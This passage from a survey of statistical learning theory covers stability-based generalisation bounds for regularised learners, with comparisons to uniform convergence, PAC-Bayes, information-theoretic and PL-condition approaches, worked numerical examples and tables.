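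Bousquet and colleagues bound the moments by grouping the examples into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on up to the whole sample. At each level they average g_i over the other members of its block, then over a block twice as large, and look at the difference. If the smaller block has m examples, the difference comes from averaging over m more of them, so its pth moment is of order γ√(pm). Given the examples outside the block, the m differences in a block are independent, and their sum is larger by only √(pm), which makes it pγm. There are n/m blocks, so each level contributes pγn, whatever m is. With log₂ n levels, the result after dividing by n is

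|R − R_emp| ≤ C(γ ln(n) ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, for a constant C.

The factor ln n comes from adding the levels one by one. Bousquet and colleagues asked whether it could be removed, and *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026) showed that it can.

The proof begins with the case where each z_i is a random sign. An exponential moment of the sum reduces to the expected value of a product of factors 1 + ε_i a_i(ε), where the ε_i are the signs and a_i is small and doesn't depend on ε_i. The proof bounds this expectation using a random map from sign vectors to sign vectors. The map draws one independent random number per coordinate, the same for all vectors, and uses it to set coordinate i of the image of x to +1 with probability (1 + a_i(x))/2. The probability that x maps to itself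 is the product of the factors (1 + x_i a_i(x))/2. Summing this probability over all sign vectors gives the original expectation, which therefore equals the average number N of fixed points of the map.

Two vectors that differ in a few coordinates are rarely both fixed points, because the shared random number would have to fall between two nearly equal thresholds in each of those coordinates. Given one fixed point, the expected number of others is K < 1.7. The number N of fixed points satisfies N ≤ 1 + N(N − 1)/2, so E[N] ≤ 1 + (K/2)E[N], and E[N] is below 7 for every n. The proof extends to general distributions by pairing each example with an independent copy and letting a random sign choose between the two.

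The resulting bound has explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − R_emp| ≤ e[33γ ln(e²/δ) + M√((2/n) ln(e²/δ))]

For n = 10,000, the main coefficient of pγ in the pth-moment bound is about 475 in the earlier proof and 32 in this one.

### The logarithm in δ has to stay

*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proved that some uniformly stable learners have a generalisation gap of order γ + M/√n. Its example has this gap with constant probability, so it doesn't show how the gap must grow as δ shrinks. Bousquet and colleagues constructed functions g_i whose sum grows like γ ln(1/δ), but the functions' values can be as large as nγ, and no learner with a loss bounded by M was known to produce them.

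In *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, Dewasurendra (2026) constructed such a learner. The inputs have exponentially many features, each a fair random sign. In some samples, one feature is +1 far more often than −1. Once the number of +1s passes a threshold, the learner's predictions depend on that feature, by an amount that grows by at most γ with each further +1. Replacing one example therefore changes the loss by at most γ. Using the feature lowers the training error because of the imbalance, but leaves the true error unchanged because the feature is balanced on fresh examples. With probability at least e^(−p), the gap between the two errors is at least a constant times γp + M√(p/n), or a constant times M if that is smaller.

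A general bound that uses only γ and M must therefore keep the term γ ln(1/δ). Dewasurendra notes that a better guarantee for a particular training method has to use another property, such as curvature. The example is not an L2-regularised learner, so it doesn't show that such learners have gaps this large.

### The comparison with current bounds

Removing ln n settles how the bound scales, but the constants matter at ordinary sample sizes. A second route uses the expected square, for which Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, also give explicit constants. A loss between 0 and M has variance at most M²/4, so their bound implies

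√E[(R − R_emp)²] ≤ 2γ + √(4γ² + M²/(4n))

and Chebyshev's inequality divides the right-hand side by √δ. With n = 10,000, ρ = M = 1 and γ = 1/(λn):

| λ | δ | Smaller of the 2002 bounds | Bound without ln n | Expected square and Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.13 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
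| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 4.57 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 3.75 | 8.11 | 1.28 |

The bound without ln n is worse than the better 2002 bound in every row, because its constant, 33e, is about 90. It is smaller than the 2002 uniform bound only when n exceeds about 34,000 at 95% confidence, or about 68,000 if λ is fixed at 0.1. Its advantage appears when λ shrinks as n grows. With n = 1,000,000 and λ = 1/√n = 0.001, it is 0.46 at 95% confidence, while the 2002 uniform bound is 2.45.

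Chebyshev's inequality gives the smallest bound at 95% confidence throughout the table. At λ = 0.1 its bound is more than seven times smaller than either 2002 bound, and it stays below the 2002 uniform bound until δ falls to about 0.0003. The 2002 pointwise bound also used Chebyshev's inequality, but started from an expected square of order Mβ, which worst-case stability reduces to γ². So when an L2-regularised learner has a Lipschitz loss with a moderate ρ, uniform stability now gives the better bound even at the confidence levels where the pointwise bound used to be better.

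### Errors that shrink like 1/n

Every bound above contains a sampling term of order M/√n, which is needed even for a procedure that ignores its data. We can avoid this term by bounding the excess error, R(w(S)) minus the lowest true error in the class, instead of the generalisation gap.

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, do this under a Bernstein condition: for some constant B,

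E[(ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(w*; z))²] ≤ B(R(w) − R(w*))

where w* minimises the true error. As a model approaches w*, its loss differs less from that of w* on each example, so there is less sampling noise in the comparison. If the excess error is r, the noise is about √(Br/n). When this noise is the only source of the excess error, r is at most about √(Br/n), and solving for r gives at most about B/n.

For a loss that is Lipschitz with constant L and strongly convex with constant μ, the condition holds with B = 2L²/μ, because its left-hand side is at most L²‖w − w*‖² and strong convexity gives ‖w − w*‖² ≤ (2/μ)(R(w) − R(w*)). Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy bound the excess error of empirical risk minimisation by a constant times L² ln(n) ln(1/δ)/(μn), and *Algorithmic Stability I* removes the ln(n) factor.

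This gives a high-probability version of the guarantee on the excess error of L2-regularised learners. Treat the penalty as part of the loss, so that μ = 2λ. The penalty's gradient at the minimiser u has length at most ρ, so 2λ‖u − w0‖ ≤ ρ. Inside the ball of that radius, the penalised loss is Lipschitz with constant 2ρ, and restricting the minimisation to the ball changes nothing. With w* now any fixed vector and D = ‖w* − w0‖, the result is

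R(u) ≤ R(w*) + λD² + Cρ² ln(1/δ)/(λn)

for a constant C. The best λ makes the excess 2ρD√(C ln(1/δ)/n). That is the same 1/√n rate as for the expected excess, and higher confidence costs only √ln(1/δ).

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy also bound the true error directly when the training error is small. For any η > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ (1 + η)R_emp + C(1 + 1/η)(γ ln n + M/n) ln(1/δ)

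If the training error is zero and γ is of order 1/n, the true error is nearly of order 1/n. They point out that these two requirements conflict for ridge regression, because a larger penalty lowers γ but raises the training error.

### Unequal examples, gradients and random seeds

Uniform stability uses one number for all n positions in the sample. Fan and Lei (2024) gave each position its own limit γ_j, a condition they call pointwise uniform stability. Each γ_j is still a worst case over all samples and all test examples, so the condition isn't a version of pointwise hypothesis stability, despite its name. Their bound depends on the root mean square of the γ_j instead of the largest. Suppose a learner multiplies the loss by 10 at 1% of the positions, chosen in advance. The largest γ_j is then 10 times the ordinary value, but the root mean square is only 1.41 times the ordinary value. Their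 bound keeps a factor of ln n, which Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen remove.

*Algorithmic Stability I* also extends the bound from numbers to vectors in a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. When a training method stops where the gradient of the training error is small, the extended bound can help determine whether the gradient of the true error is small too. Bounding the gradient's d components separately would give a result that depends on d, whereas the constants in the Hilbert-space bound don't depend on the dimension.

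The theorem's other use is for training that depends on a random seed. For a fixed sample and test example, the loss is a function of the seed, and such functions form a Hilbert space whose norm is the root mean square over seeds. The theorem then bounds the root-mean-square gap over seeds for all but a fraction δ of samples. It requires stability only in mean square over seeds, so a few seeds may be unstable.

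### What the averaged notion still covers

Some learners, such as the k-nearest-neighbour rule, have no useful uniform stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that when the rule predicts the average label of the k neighbours and the loss is the absolute error, its uniform stability is only the trivial one, the full range of the labels. Its hypothesis stability for the 0–1 loss is still at most k/n.

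The averaged notion can also use the distribution of the data. For a linear model whose loss changes by at most the change in the prediction, deleting z_i moves the parameters by at most ‖x_i‖/(2λn). The loss at z_i then changes by at most ‖x_i‖²/(2λn), and the loss at a fresh x by at most ‖x_i‖‖x‖/(2λn). Averaging gives

β₂ ≤ E[‖x‖²]/(2λn) and β₁ ≤ (E‖x‖)²/(2λn)

whereas uniform stability has to use the square of the largest possible length.

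Suppose that 99% of inputs have length 1 and 1% have length 10, with n = 10,000, λ = 1, M = 1 and δ = 0.05. The worst-case γ is 0.01, so the 2002 uniform bound is 2.47 and the bound from the expected square is 0.18. The corrected pointwise bound, which uses β₁ + β₂, is 0.10. If instead one input in 10,000 has length 100, the worst-case γ is 1 and every bound based on it is vacuous, but the pointwise bound is still 0.10.

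Neither of the relaxed worst-case notions helps here. About 63% of samples contain at least one of the rare inputs, so samples with a large effect are too common to treat as exceptions. Since such an input can occur at any position, every γ_j in pointwise uniform stability equals the largest.

Averaged stability alone cannot give a high-confidence bound, even with a sharper inequality. The rule that fails completely whenever a training input lands in one small interval has β_rep = 0.01 and a gap of 1 on 1% of samples, so for δ below 0.01 its pointwise stability is compatible with the worst possible gap. A guarantee at that level needs some control over how large the rare changes are. Lei and colleagues (2026), whose result Dewasurendra summarises, use an intermediate condition in which the limit on the effect of a replacement is random with a finite pth moment. The resulting failure probabilities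 decay partly like a Gaussian tail and partly like a power of the deviation.

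## 2004–2026: stability compared with other routes to generalisation

For L2-regularised learners with a Lipschitz loss, we can write the main kinds of generalisation bound in terms of n, λ, ρ and M, so they are easy to compare.

### Uniform convergence inside a ball

A uniform convergence bound must hold for every model that training could return, and the penalty keeps that set small. If the loss at w0 is at most M, then comparing F_S(u) with F_S(w0), as we did for squared loss, shows that for every sample the minimiser u lies in the ball of radius √(M/λ) around w0. A bound on the gap that holds everywhere in the ball therefore holds for u.

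The usual tool for such a bound is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs:

Rad = E[ max over f in the class of (1/n) Σ ε_i f(z_i) ]

where the ε_i are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. For functions with values +1 and −1, it is 1 if the class can reproduce every pattern of signs on the sample. For a class with only one function it is 0.

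Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) review the standard derivation in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. The expected value of the largest gap in a class is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of its losses. If the loss changes by at most σ times the change in the prediction, the complexity of the losses is at most σ times the complexity of the predictions. For linear predictions w·x, with inputs no longer than R and w in a ball of radius B, the complexity is at most BR/√n. Since ρ = σR, setting B = √(M/λ) gives

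E[gap] ≤ 2ρ√(M/(λn))

Moving the centre of the ball, w0, adds the same function to every member of the class, which leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged. So this bound, like the stability bound, doesn't depend on w0.

Stability bounds the expected generalisation gap by γ = ρ²/(λn), while uniform convergence bounds it by 2√(Mγ). The stability bound is smaller whenever γ < 4M, which includes every case in which either bound is informative. Uniform convergence gives a larger bound in these cases because it covers every model in the ball, including those that training never returns.

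At high confidence, uniform convergence can instead give the smaller bound. Replacing one example changes the largest gap between true and empirical risk in the ball by at most M/n, so McDiarmid's inequality adds only M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the uniform convergence bound. The table uses the support vector machine from the previous comparison, with n = 10,000 and ρ = M = 1. For 95% and 99.9% confidence, the stability figure is the smallest of the uniform stability and pointwise hypothesis stability bounds computed in that comparison.

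| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap, stability | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Expected gap, uniform convergence | 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.2 |
| 95% confidence, stability | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| 95% confidence, uniform convergence | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| 99.9% confidence, stability | 0.056 | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| 99.9% confidence, uniform convergence | 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.22 |

The advantage of stability for the expected gap also shrinks if we compare true errors instead of gaps. If we drop the penalty and minimise the training error over the ball ‖w − w0‖ ≤ D, uniform convergence bounds the expected excess error over the best model in the ball by 2ρD/√n, the same bound that stability gives for the best λ. Hardt and Recht find a similar agreement for classes that a plane can separate with a margin, where stability and Rademacher complexity give error bounds of the same order.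 In *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues also quote a sharper uniform result for linear predictors with a penalty, in which the excess of the penalised objective is of order ρ² ln(1/δ)/(λn). For linear predictors, then, stability mainly offers a shorter proof and better constants for the expected gap.

### A coordinate that no example covers

The argument above works only for losses that depend on w only through a linear prediction. For other Lipschitz losses, the simplest approach is to cover the ball with a fine grid and bound the gap at every grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters d, and the bound depends on its logarithm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the gap is then at most of order ρB√(d ln(n) ln(d/δ)/n). For the image network with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images, √(d/n) alone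 is 5.7.

They also gave an example in which uniform convergence fails when d is large. Each training example is a mask α, a list of d independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. The model is a vector w of length at most 1, and its loss is

ℓ(w; α) = ‖α∗w‖

where ∗ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The loss is thus the length of w after the mask has set some coordinates to zero. It is convex and Lipschitz with ρ = 1, and the best model is w = 0, which has no loss on any mask.

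With n = 10 and d = 1,024, a given coordinate is 0 in all ten masks with probability 1/1,024. On average there is one such coordinate, and there is at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 = 0.632. If j is such a coordinate, the vector e_j, with 1 at position j and 0 elsewhere, has zero loss on the ten training masks, so it minimises the training error. On a fresh mask, coordinate j is 1 with probability 1/2, so the true error of e_j is 1/2.

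Consider a learner that returns e_j for the first unseen coordinate, or 0 if there is none. It minimises the training error on every sample, but its true error averages 0.32. It is also very unstable. If we delete one mask, the other nine leave some coordinate unseen with probability 0.86. The learner then chooses such a coordinate, and the deleted mask covers it with probability 1/2. The average change in loss at the deleted example is therefore β₂ = 0.43.

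Although w = 0 also has zero training error, the failure does not depend on how ties are broken. In infinitely many dimensions, adding the small term 0.01 Σ 2^(−j)(w_j − 1)² to the loss gives the training loss a unique minimiser, whose true error is at least 1/2 for every n, while w = 0 has a true error of 0.01.

If we add the penalty λ‖w‖² to the original loss instead, w = 0 becomes the only minimiser, but this test is too easy because the penalty is centred on the right answer. So we change the penalty to λ‖w − e₁‖², whose centre e₁ has a true error of 1/2, and set λ = 0.1. If k of the ten masks cover the first coordinate, the minimiser is te₁, with t = 1 − k/2 for k < 2 and t = 0 otherwise. Only 11 in 1,024 samples have k < 2, and the true error averages 0.003. The unpenalised learner fails because it can put weight on any of the 1,024 coordinates that the data happened to miss. The penalised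 learner can put weight only on the first coordinate, which we fixed before drawing the data and which the data rarely miss.

With ρ = D = 1, the general stability guarantee, 2ρD/√n, is 0.63 for n = 10, which is too weak to be useful here. For n = 1,000 it is 0.063 in any dimension d, while unregularised empirical risk minimisation can still fail if d ≥ 2^1,000.

The penalty doesn't restore uniform convergence, because it adds the same amount to the training and true objectives and so cancels from the gap between them. The gap at e_j is still 1/2. Shrinking the ball doesn't help either, since te_j has a gap of t/2 for any t. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) stress that limiting ‖w‖ is therefore no substitute for the penalty. They use the more general loss ‖α∗(w − x)‖, where x is a target point. As n grows, the limit on ‖w‖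 must shrink to 0 if x is always 0, but approach 1 if x is always e₁. No single schedule works for both cases, whereas a penalty with λ of order 1/√n does.

The example also shows why the optimisation has to be accurate. With w0 = 0, the vector te_j raises the penalised training objective by only λt² but has a true error of t/2. With λ = 0.1 and t = 0.1, a solution within 0.001 of the minimum can have a true error of 0.05. For linear predictors, the sharper uniform result rules this out because it bounds the excess true objective by a constant times the excess training objective, plus a term that shrinks with n.

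In this example, minimisation without a penalty needs n to exceed about log₂ d, because a smaller sample is likely to miss a coordinate. *Lecture 7* (Livni, 2021) cites a construction by Feldman (2016) that raises the requirement from log d to d. The masks switch d perpendicular directions on and off, but a d-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are far from parallel to each other. Feldman built the loss from those directions, so a sample smaller than a constant fraction of d is likely to miss one.

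Feldman's lower bound implies that unpenalised minimisation needs at least on the order of d/ε + 1/ε² examples to come within ε of the best true error, with ρ and the radius of the ball equal to 1. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved that this many examples are also enough, up to logarithmic factors, whereas uniform convergence needs about d/ε². For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the penalised learner needs 400 examples. Ignoring constants, unpenalised minimisation needs roughly 100,000 and uniform convergence 1,000,000.

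This separation requires a loss that isn't a function of a single linear prediction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if the loss in a prediction problem is convex in w for both positive and negative labels, the prediction must essentially be linear in w, and then uniform convergence holds.

### Must a learner that works be stable?

The penalty makes learning possible in the unseen-coordinate example by making the learner stable. In 2004, Mukherjee and colleagues had already proved that plain empirical risk minimisation must be stable to be consistent, meaning that its true error approaches R*, the lowest true error in the class, as n grows, for every distribution. They showed that, with a bounded loss, it is consistent exactly when the change in loss at a deleted example tends to zero in probability for every distribution, a condition equivalent to β₂ → 0.

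One direction follows quickly from the equality for exact minimisers, β₂ = E[R_loo] − E[R_emp]. The expected training error is at most R*, because the minimiser fits the sample at least as well as the best fixed model does. The expected leave-one-out error is the expected true error after training on n − 1 examples. Therefore

E[R_{n−1}] ≤ R* + β₂

This is why β₂ alone is enough here, although it isn't for arbitrary procedures. The counterexamples to the 2002 theorem do not minimise the training error.

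For the converse, suppose the learner is consistent, so that E[R_{n−1}] approaches R*. If the expected training error also approaches R*, then β₂ → 0. Mukherjee and colleagues derived this from uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected in 2010 that that argument therefore covers only problems that uniform convergence already characterises, and gave a proof that doesn't need uniform convergence.

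Their proof assumes only that some learner works for every distribution. They run that learner on a small random subsample of the training sample. If we treat the full training sample as the distribution, the resulting model's training error must be close to the lowest possible. The subsample is also a draw from the real distribution, so the model's true error must be close to R*. The rest of the training sample is fresh data for this model, so its training error and true error are close to each other. Hence the lowest training error is close to R*.

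From this they proved that a problem is learnable if and only if there is a stable learner whose training error approaches the minimum. Here, stable means that the change in loss at the worst test example, averaged over which training example we replace, tends to zero for every sample. They build such a learner by taking one that works and training it on only the first √n examples. With n = 10,000, replacing any of the last 9,900 examples then has no effect, so the average change is at most 0.01M however erratic the original learner is. But the new learner is only as accurate as the old one with 100 examples. The theorem therefore characterises which problems are learnable, but it doesn't help much in choosing a learner.

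A learner can be consistent without being stable. Suppose examples are numbers in [0, 1], a model is a finite set of numbers, and the loss is 1 if a new example belongs to the set. One learner returns its own training sample, or the empty set if the sample contains a repeat. For a continuous distribution, its training error is 1 and its true error is 0. It is not stable, because replacing a training example changes the loss at that example from 1 to 0. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues nevertheless prove that it is consistent for every distribution.

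### PAC-Bayes and information

PAC-Bayes bounds concern a learner that returns a probability distribution Q over models, and they compare Q with a distribution P that we fix before seeing the data. The distance between them is the relative entropy KL(Q‖P), which is zero when Q = P and grows as Q concentrates on models that are unlikely under P. In a version by Catoni that Ebtekar and colleagues quote, for any η > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

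E_Q[R − R_emp] ≤ ηM²/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/η

To apply this to the L2-regularised minimiser u, we have to add noise to u, because a distribution concentrated on one point has infinite relative entropy to any smooth P. Let P and Q be normal distributions centred at w0 and u respectively, with standard deviation τ in every direction. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖u − w0‖²/(2τ²), which enters the bound as an L2 penalty of strength λ = 1/(2ητ²). Choosing u to minimise the bound is therefore regularised empirical risk minimisation, apart from the effect of the noise on the training error.

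The penalty confines u to a ball, so KL(Q‖P) is at most M/(2λτ²), and we can choose the best η in advance:

E_Q[R − R_emp] ≤ M√((M/(2λτ²) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

With n = 10,000, λ = 0.1, ρ = M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound for τ = 1 is 0.020, which is smaller than any of the stability bounds. But it applies to the noisy model, whose prediction at an input of length 1 has a standard deviation of 1. This is as large as the margin at which the hinge loss reaches zero, and the noise would raise the training error considerably.

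In a linear model, the noise changes the loss by at most 0.8ρτ on average. This can affect both the training error and the true error, so the bound for u itself is 1.6ρτ larger than the bound with noise. At the best τ, about 0.1, the bound for u is 0.32, compared with 0.075 from uniform convergence and 0.033 from stability. The bound for u shrinks only like (λn)^(−1/4).

Information-theoretic bounds replace the relative entropy with the mutual information I(S; w), which measures how much the trained parameters reveal about the sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, trace them to papers by Russo and Zou in 2016 and Xu and Raginsky in 2017. We can derive the basic bound from the PAC-Bayes argument by averaging over samples. If P is the average of Q over all samples, the average of KL(Q‖P) is exactly I(S; w), and the best η gives

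|E[R − R_emp]| ≤ M√(I(S; w)/(2n))

For the squared-loss example with 100 values of z equal to 1 or −1 and λ = 0.1, the minimiser is Σz_j/120. It determines only how many of the values are 1, which amounts to 3.03 nats (natural-logarithm units) of information about the sample. The loss is at most 1.68, so the mutual-information bound on the expected gap is 0.21, compared with a stability bound of 0.34 and an exact value of 0.0083. If z is continuous, the minimiser generally carries infinite information about the sample, so the mutual-information bound is useless, although the learner is just as stable.

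Noise again repairs this, and stability makes the repair cheap. Replacing an example moves u by at most ρ/(λn). By the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds a variance by the effects of replacing one variable at a time, the variance of u is at most ρ²/(2λ²n). Adding noise of standard deviation τ in each direction then limits the mutual information to ρ²/(4λ²nτ²). The expected gap of the noisy model is at most

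Mρ/(√8 · λnτ)

which has the same 1/(λn) rate as stability. For u itself, the allowance for noise brings back a rate of 1/√(λn). With the numbers used above, the best such bound on the expected gap is 0.048, against 0.001 from stability directly.

### Networks that fit random labels

The random-labels experiment that Hardt, Recht and three co-authors published in 2017 is a problem for uniform stability as well as for uniform convergence. Uniform stability is a maximum over all samples, so it is the same for a training procedure whether the labels are true or random. On random labels, the network's generalisation gap is 0.9. The expected gap is at most the uniform stability in its replacement form, so that stability must be at least 0.9 for the 0–1 loss. No bound based on it can be below 0.9, although the gap for such a network was only 0.11 to 0.14 with the true labels. Rademacher complexity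 has the same difficulty, because it measures the ability to fit random signs.

A strong enough L2 penalty prevents a learner with a convex Lipschitz loss from fitting random labels. Any model's expected hinge loss on random labels is at least 1, and the expected gap between this loss and the training loss is at most ρ²/(λn), so the expected training loss is at least 1 − ρ²/(λn). For ρ = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.99. A learner can fit random labels closely only if λ is not much larger than ρ²/n, and then the stability bound is uninformative. The experiment is therefore consistent with the theory, but it shows that the theory can't explain networks that can fit anything and still generalise.

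One reply is to let stability depend on the distribution, as pointwise hypothesis stability does. But if a model fits its training data perfectly, its 0–1 loss at z_i is zero before z_i is deleted, so β₂ is the expected leave-one-out error, which equals the expected true error after training on n − 1 examples. β₂ then distinguishes true labels from random ones only because it is the quantity we wanted to predict. To use it, we need a bound that we can calculate from other properties of the problem.

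Information-theoretic bounds also distinguish random labels from true ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes must carry at least 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000, nats of information about its sample, so its bound is at least √(ln 10/2) = 1.07. With true labels the information could be much smaller. Ebtekar and colleagues count a 2019 PAC-Bayes bound by Zhou and colleagues among the positive results. That bound is informative for networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million images, and relies on such networks being compressible.

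Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker keep stability but measure it near the observed sample. They point out that worst-case bounds on uniform stability are uninformative even for small neural networks. Their method computes a region that contains every parameter vector that training could produce if someone replaced one example, and uses it to bound ε(S), the largest resulting change in loss. One sample's ε(S) doesn't bound the expected gap, because other samples could be less stable. So they define

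B(S) = max over datasets S′ of ε(S′) · e^(−a·d(S, S′))

where d(S, S′) is the number of examples that differ and a > 0 is fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap is at most

B(S) · exp(a√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + na²/8)

With a = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9. The method avoids the random-labels objection because it gives distant datasets very little weight. Randomising the labels of 50,000 images changes about 45,000 of them, and the resulting dataset has weight e^(−201). For L2-regularised learners, ε(S′) is at most ρ²/(λn) for every dataset S′, so the method recovers the usual rate with a worse constant. It bounds the average gap over samples rather than the gap of the trained network. In experiments that included classification layers on top of large language models, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other rigorous ones.

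### Which models to prefer

Ebtekar and colleagues make a broader criticism of both stability and uniform convergence. A bound on the gap between training error and true error guarantees low true error only if the training error is low, and these theories do not explain why it should be. They start from the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that any learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

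They illustrate this with functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. One candidate is f(x) = x, from the class a₁x + a₀. Another is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, from the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both fit the data, but the first predicts f(0) = 0 and the second predicts f(0) = 9. Each class has 361 members, so a bound based on class size treats them identically, and a preference for the straight line needs some other justification.

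The same holds for the other measures. VC dimension doesn't change if we flip every classifier's labels on a fixed set of inputs. A PAC-Bayes bound on the gap doesn't change if we apply the same invertible transformation to P and Q. Uniform stability depends only on how much the loss can change when one training example changes, not on which models the learner favours.

They propose a modified form of Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. Their version favours programs that are short given the information already available to the learner. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it is an ideal to compare learners with and does not replace the bounds.

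For L2-regularised learning, the criticism is about the choice of w0. The stability term doesn't depend on w0, and choosing a w0 that makes the bias term λD² small requires knowledge from outside the training sample.

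## 2017–2024: curvature of the loss in place of a penalty

The stability proof for L2-regularised learners uses the penalty only to make the objective rise at least quadratically away from its minimum. A training loss that already rises this way should give a stable learner without any penalty. But strong convexity requires a unique minimiser, and many losses have infinitely many, as least squares does when there are more parameters than examples. Charles and Papailiopoulos therefore worked with two weaker conditions.

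### Quadratic growth and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Write f_S for the training loss without a penalty and f* for its minimum. The loss satisfies quadratic growth with constant μ > 0 if, for every w,

f_S(w) − f* ≥ (μ/2)‖w − w_p‖²

where w_p is the global minimiser nearest to w. It satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if

½‖∇f_S(w)‖² ≥ μ(f_S(w) − f*)

Under PL, the gradient is large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, so every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Strong convexity implies PL, and PL implies quadratic growth, with the same μ.

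Neither condition requires a unique minimiser. For the single coin flip (0, 1), where Λ_min = 0, the loss is (a − 1)² and both conditions hold with μ = 2. For any least-squares problem, μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian. The loss need not be convex either. For example, w² + 3 sin²w curves downwards around w = π/2, but its slope is zero only at w = 0, and it satisfies PL with μ = 0.17.

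### Any algorithm that gets close to a minimum

Suppose the loss on each example is ρ-Lipschitz and f_S satisfies PL with the same μ for every sample. Charles and Papailiopoulos prove that any algorithm that ends near a global minimiser then has

β₂ ≤ 2ρ²/(μ(n − 1)) + an optimisation error

Let w₁ and w₂ be the parameters that the algorithm returns with and without z_i, and let u and v be the exact minimisers near them. The proof splits the change in loss at z_i into three terms:

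|ℓ(w₁; z_i) − ℓ(w₂; z_i)| ≤ |ℓ(w₁; z_i) − ℓ(u; z_i)| + |ℓ(u; z_i) − ℓ(v; z_i)| + |ℓ(v; z_i) − ℓ(w₂; z_i)|

The first and third terms are the optimisation error. The middle term compares exact minimisers. Here f_{S∖i} averages over n − 1 examples, which doesn't affect its minimisers because there is no penalty. The loss at z_i is then nf_S − (n − 1)f_{S∖i}, so

ℓ(v; z_i) − ℓ(u; z_i) = n[f_S(v) − f_S(u)] + (n − 1)[f_{S∖i}(u) − f_{S∖i}(v)]

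As in Sutherland's proof, the gradient of f_S at v has length at most ρ/n, so the PL condition gives f_S(v) − f_S(u) ≤ ρ²/(2μn²). The second bracket is at most ρ²/(2μ(n − 1)²) for the same reason. The middle term is therefore below ρ²/(μ(n − 1)). The published value is twice as large because the published proof drops the ½ from the PL condition. A μ-strongly convex objective gives almost the same bound, ρ²/(μn).

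The two outer terms, which make up the optimisation error, add at most 2ρε if the algorithm ends within a distance ε of a minimiser. They add at most 2ρ√(2ε/μ) if its training loss is within ε of the minimum, and at most 2ρε/μ if its gradient is no longer than ε. With ρ = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the middle term is 0.001. To keep the optimisation error to that size, the training loss must be within about 0.00000001 of the minimum, or the gradient shorter than 0.00005. The gradient is the more practical check, since it doesn't require knowing the minimum.

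### The missing bound at fresh examples

Charles and Papailiopoulos put this β₂ into the uncorrected form of the 2002 theorem, but the theorem also needs β₁. Their identity for the middle term holds only at the deleted example, and u and v can be far apart in a valley of minimisers. However, assuming PL for every sample also gives a bound on β₁.

To see this for exact minimisers, add a fresh example z to both S and S∖i. Let p minimise the training loss on the larger of the two new samples and p′ the loss on the smaller. By the argument above, leaving z out raises the loss at z by at most ρ²/(μ(n − 1)) in either case. It remains to compare p with p′. At p′, the training loss on the larger sample has a gradient no longer than ρ/(n + 1), and PL guarantees a minimiser within 1/μ times that length. Take p to be this minimiser. The losses of p and p′ at z then differ by at most ρ²/(μ(n + 1)), so

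|ℓ(u; z) − ℓ(v; z)| ≤ 2ρ²/(μ(n − 1))

The same number therefore bounds both β₁ and β₂, and the formula with the constant 12 is correct. Since the inequality holds for every sample and every z, it also gives uniform stability. Charles and Papailiopoulos proved uniform stability only under an extra assumption, which they call extremely strict, about which minimiser the algorithm picks.

The bound is weak when μ is small. Suppose a model can fit any n examples exactly, and that when it fits all but one, its loss on the last is G. Its average loss is then G/n and its gradient is at most ρ/n, so PL requires μ ≤ ρ²/(2nG). This makes ρ²/(μn) at least 2G, so the bound doesn't improve with more data. In least squares, μ can stay constant as n grows only if there are more examples than directions in which the inputs vary. Depth can also shrink μ. For a network of K linear layers, Charles and Papailiopoulos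 prove PL wherever every layer keeps at least a fraction τ of any vector's length, with μ proportional to Kτ^(2K−2). With ten layers and τ = 0.5, Kτ^(2K−2) is about 0.00004.

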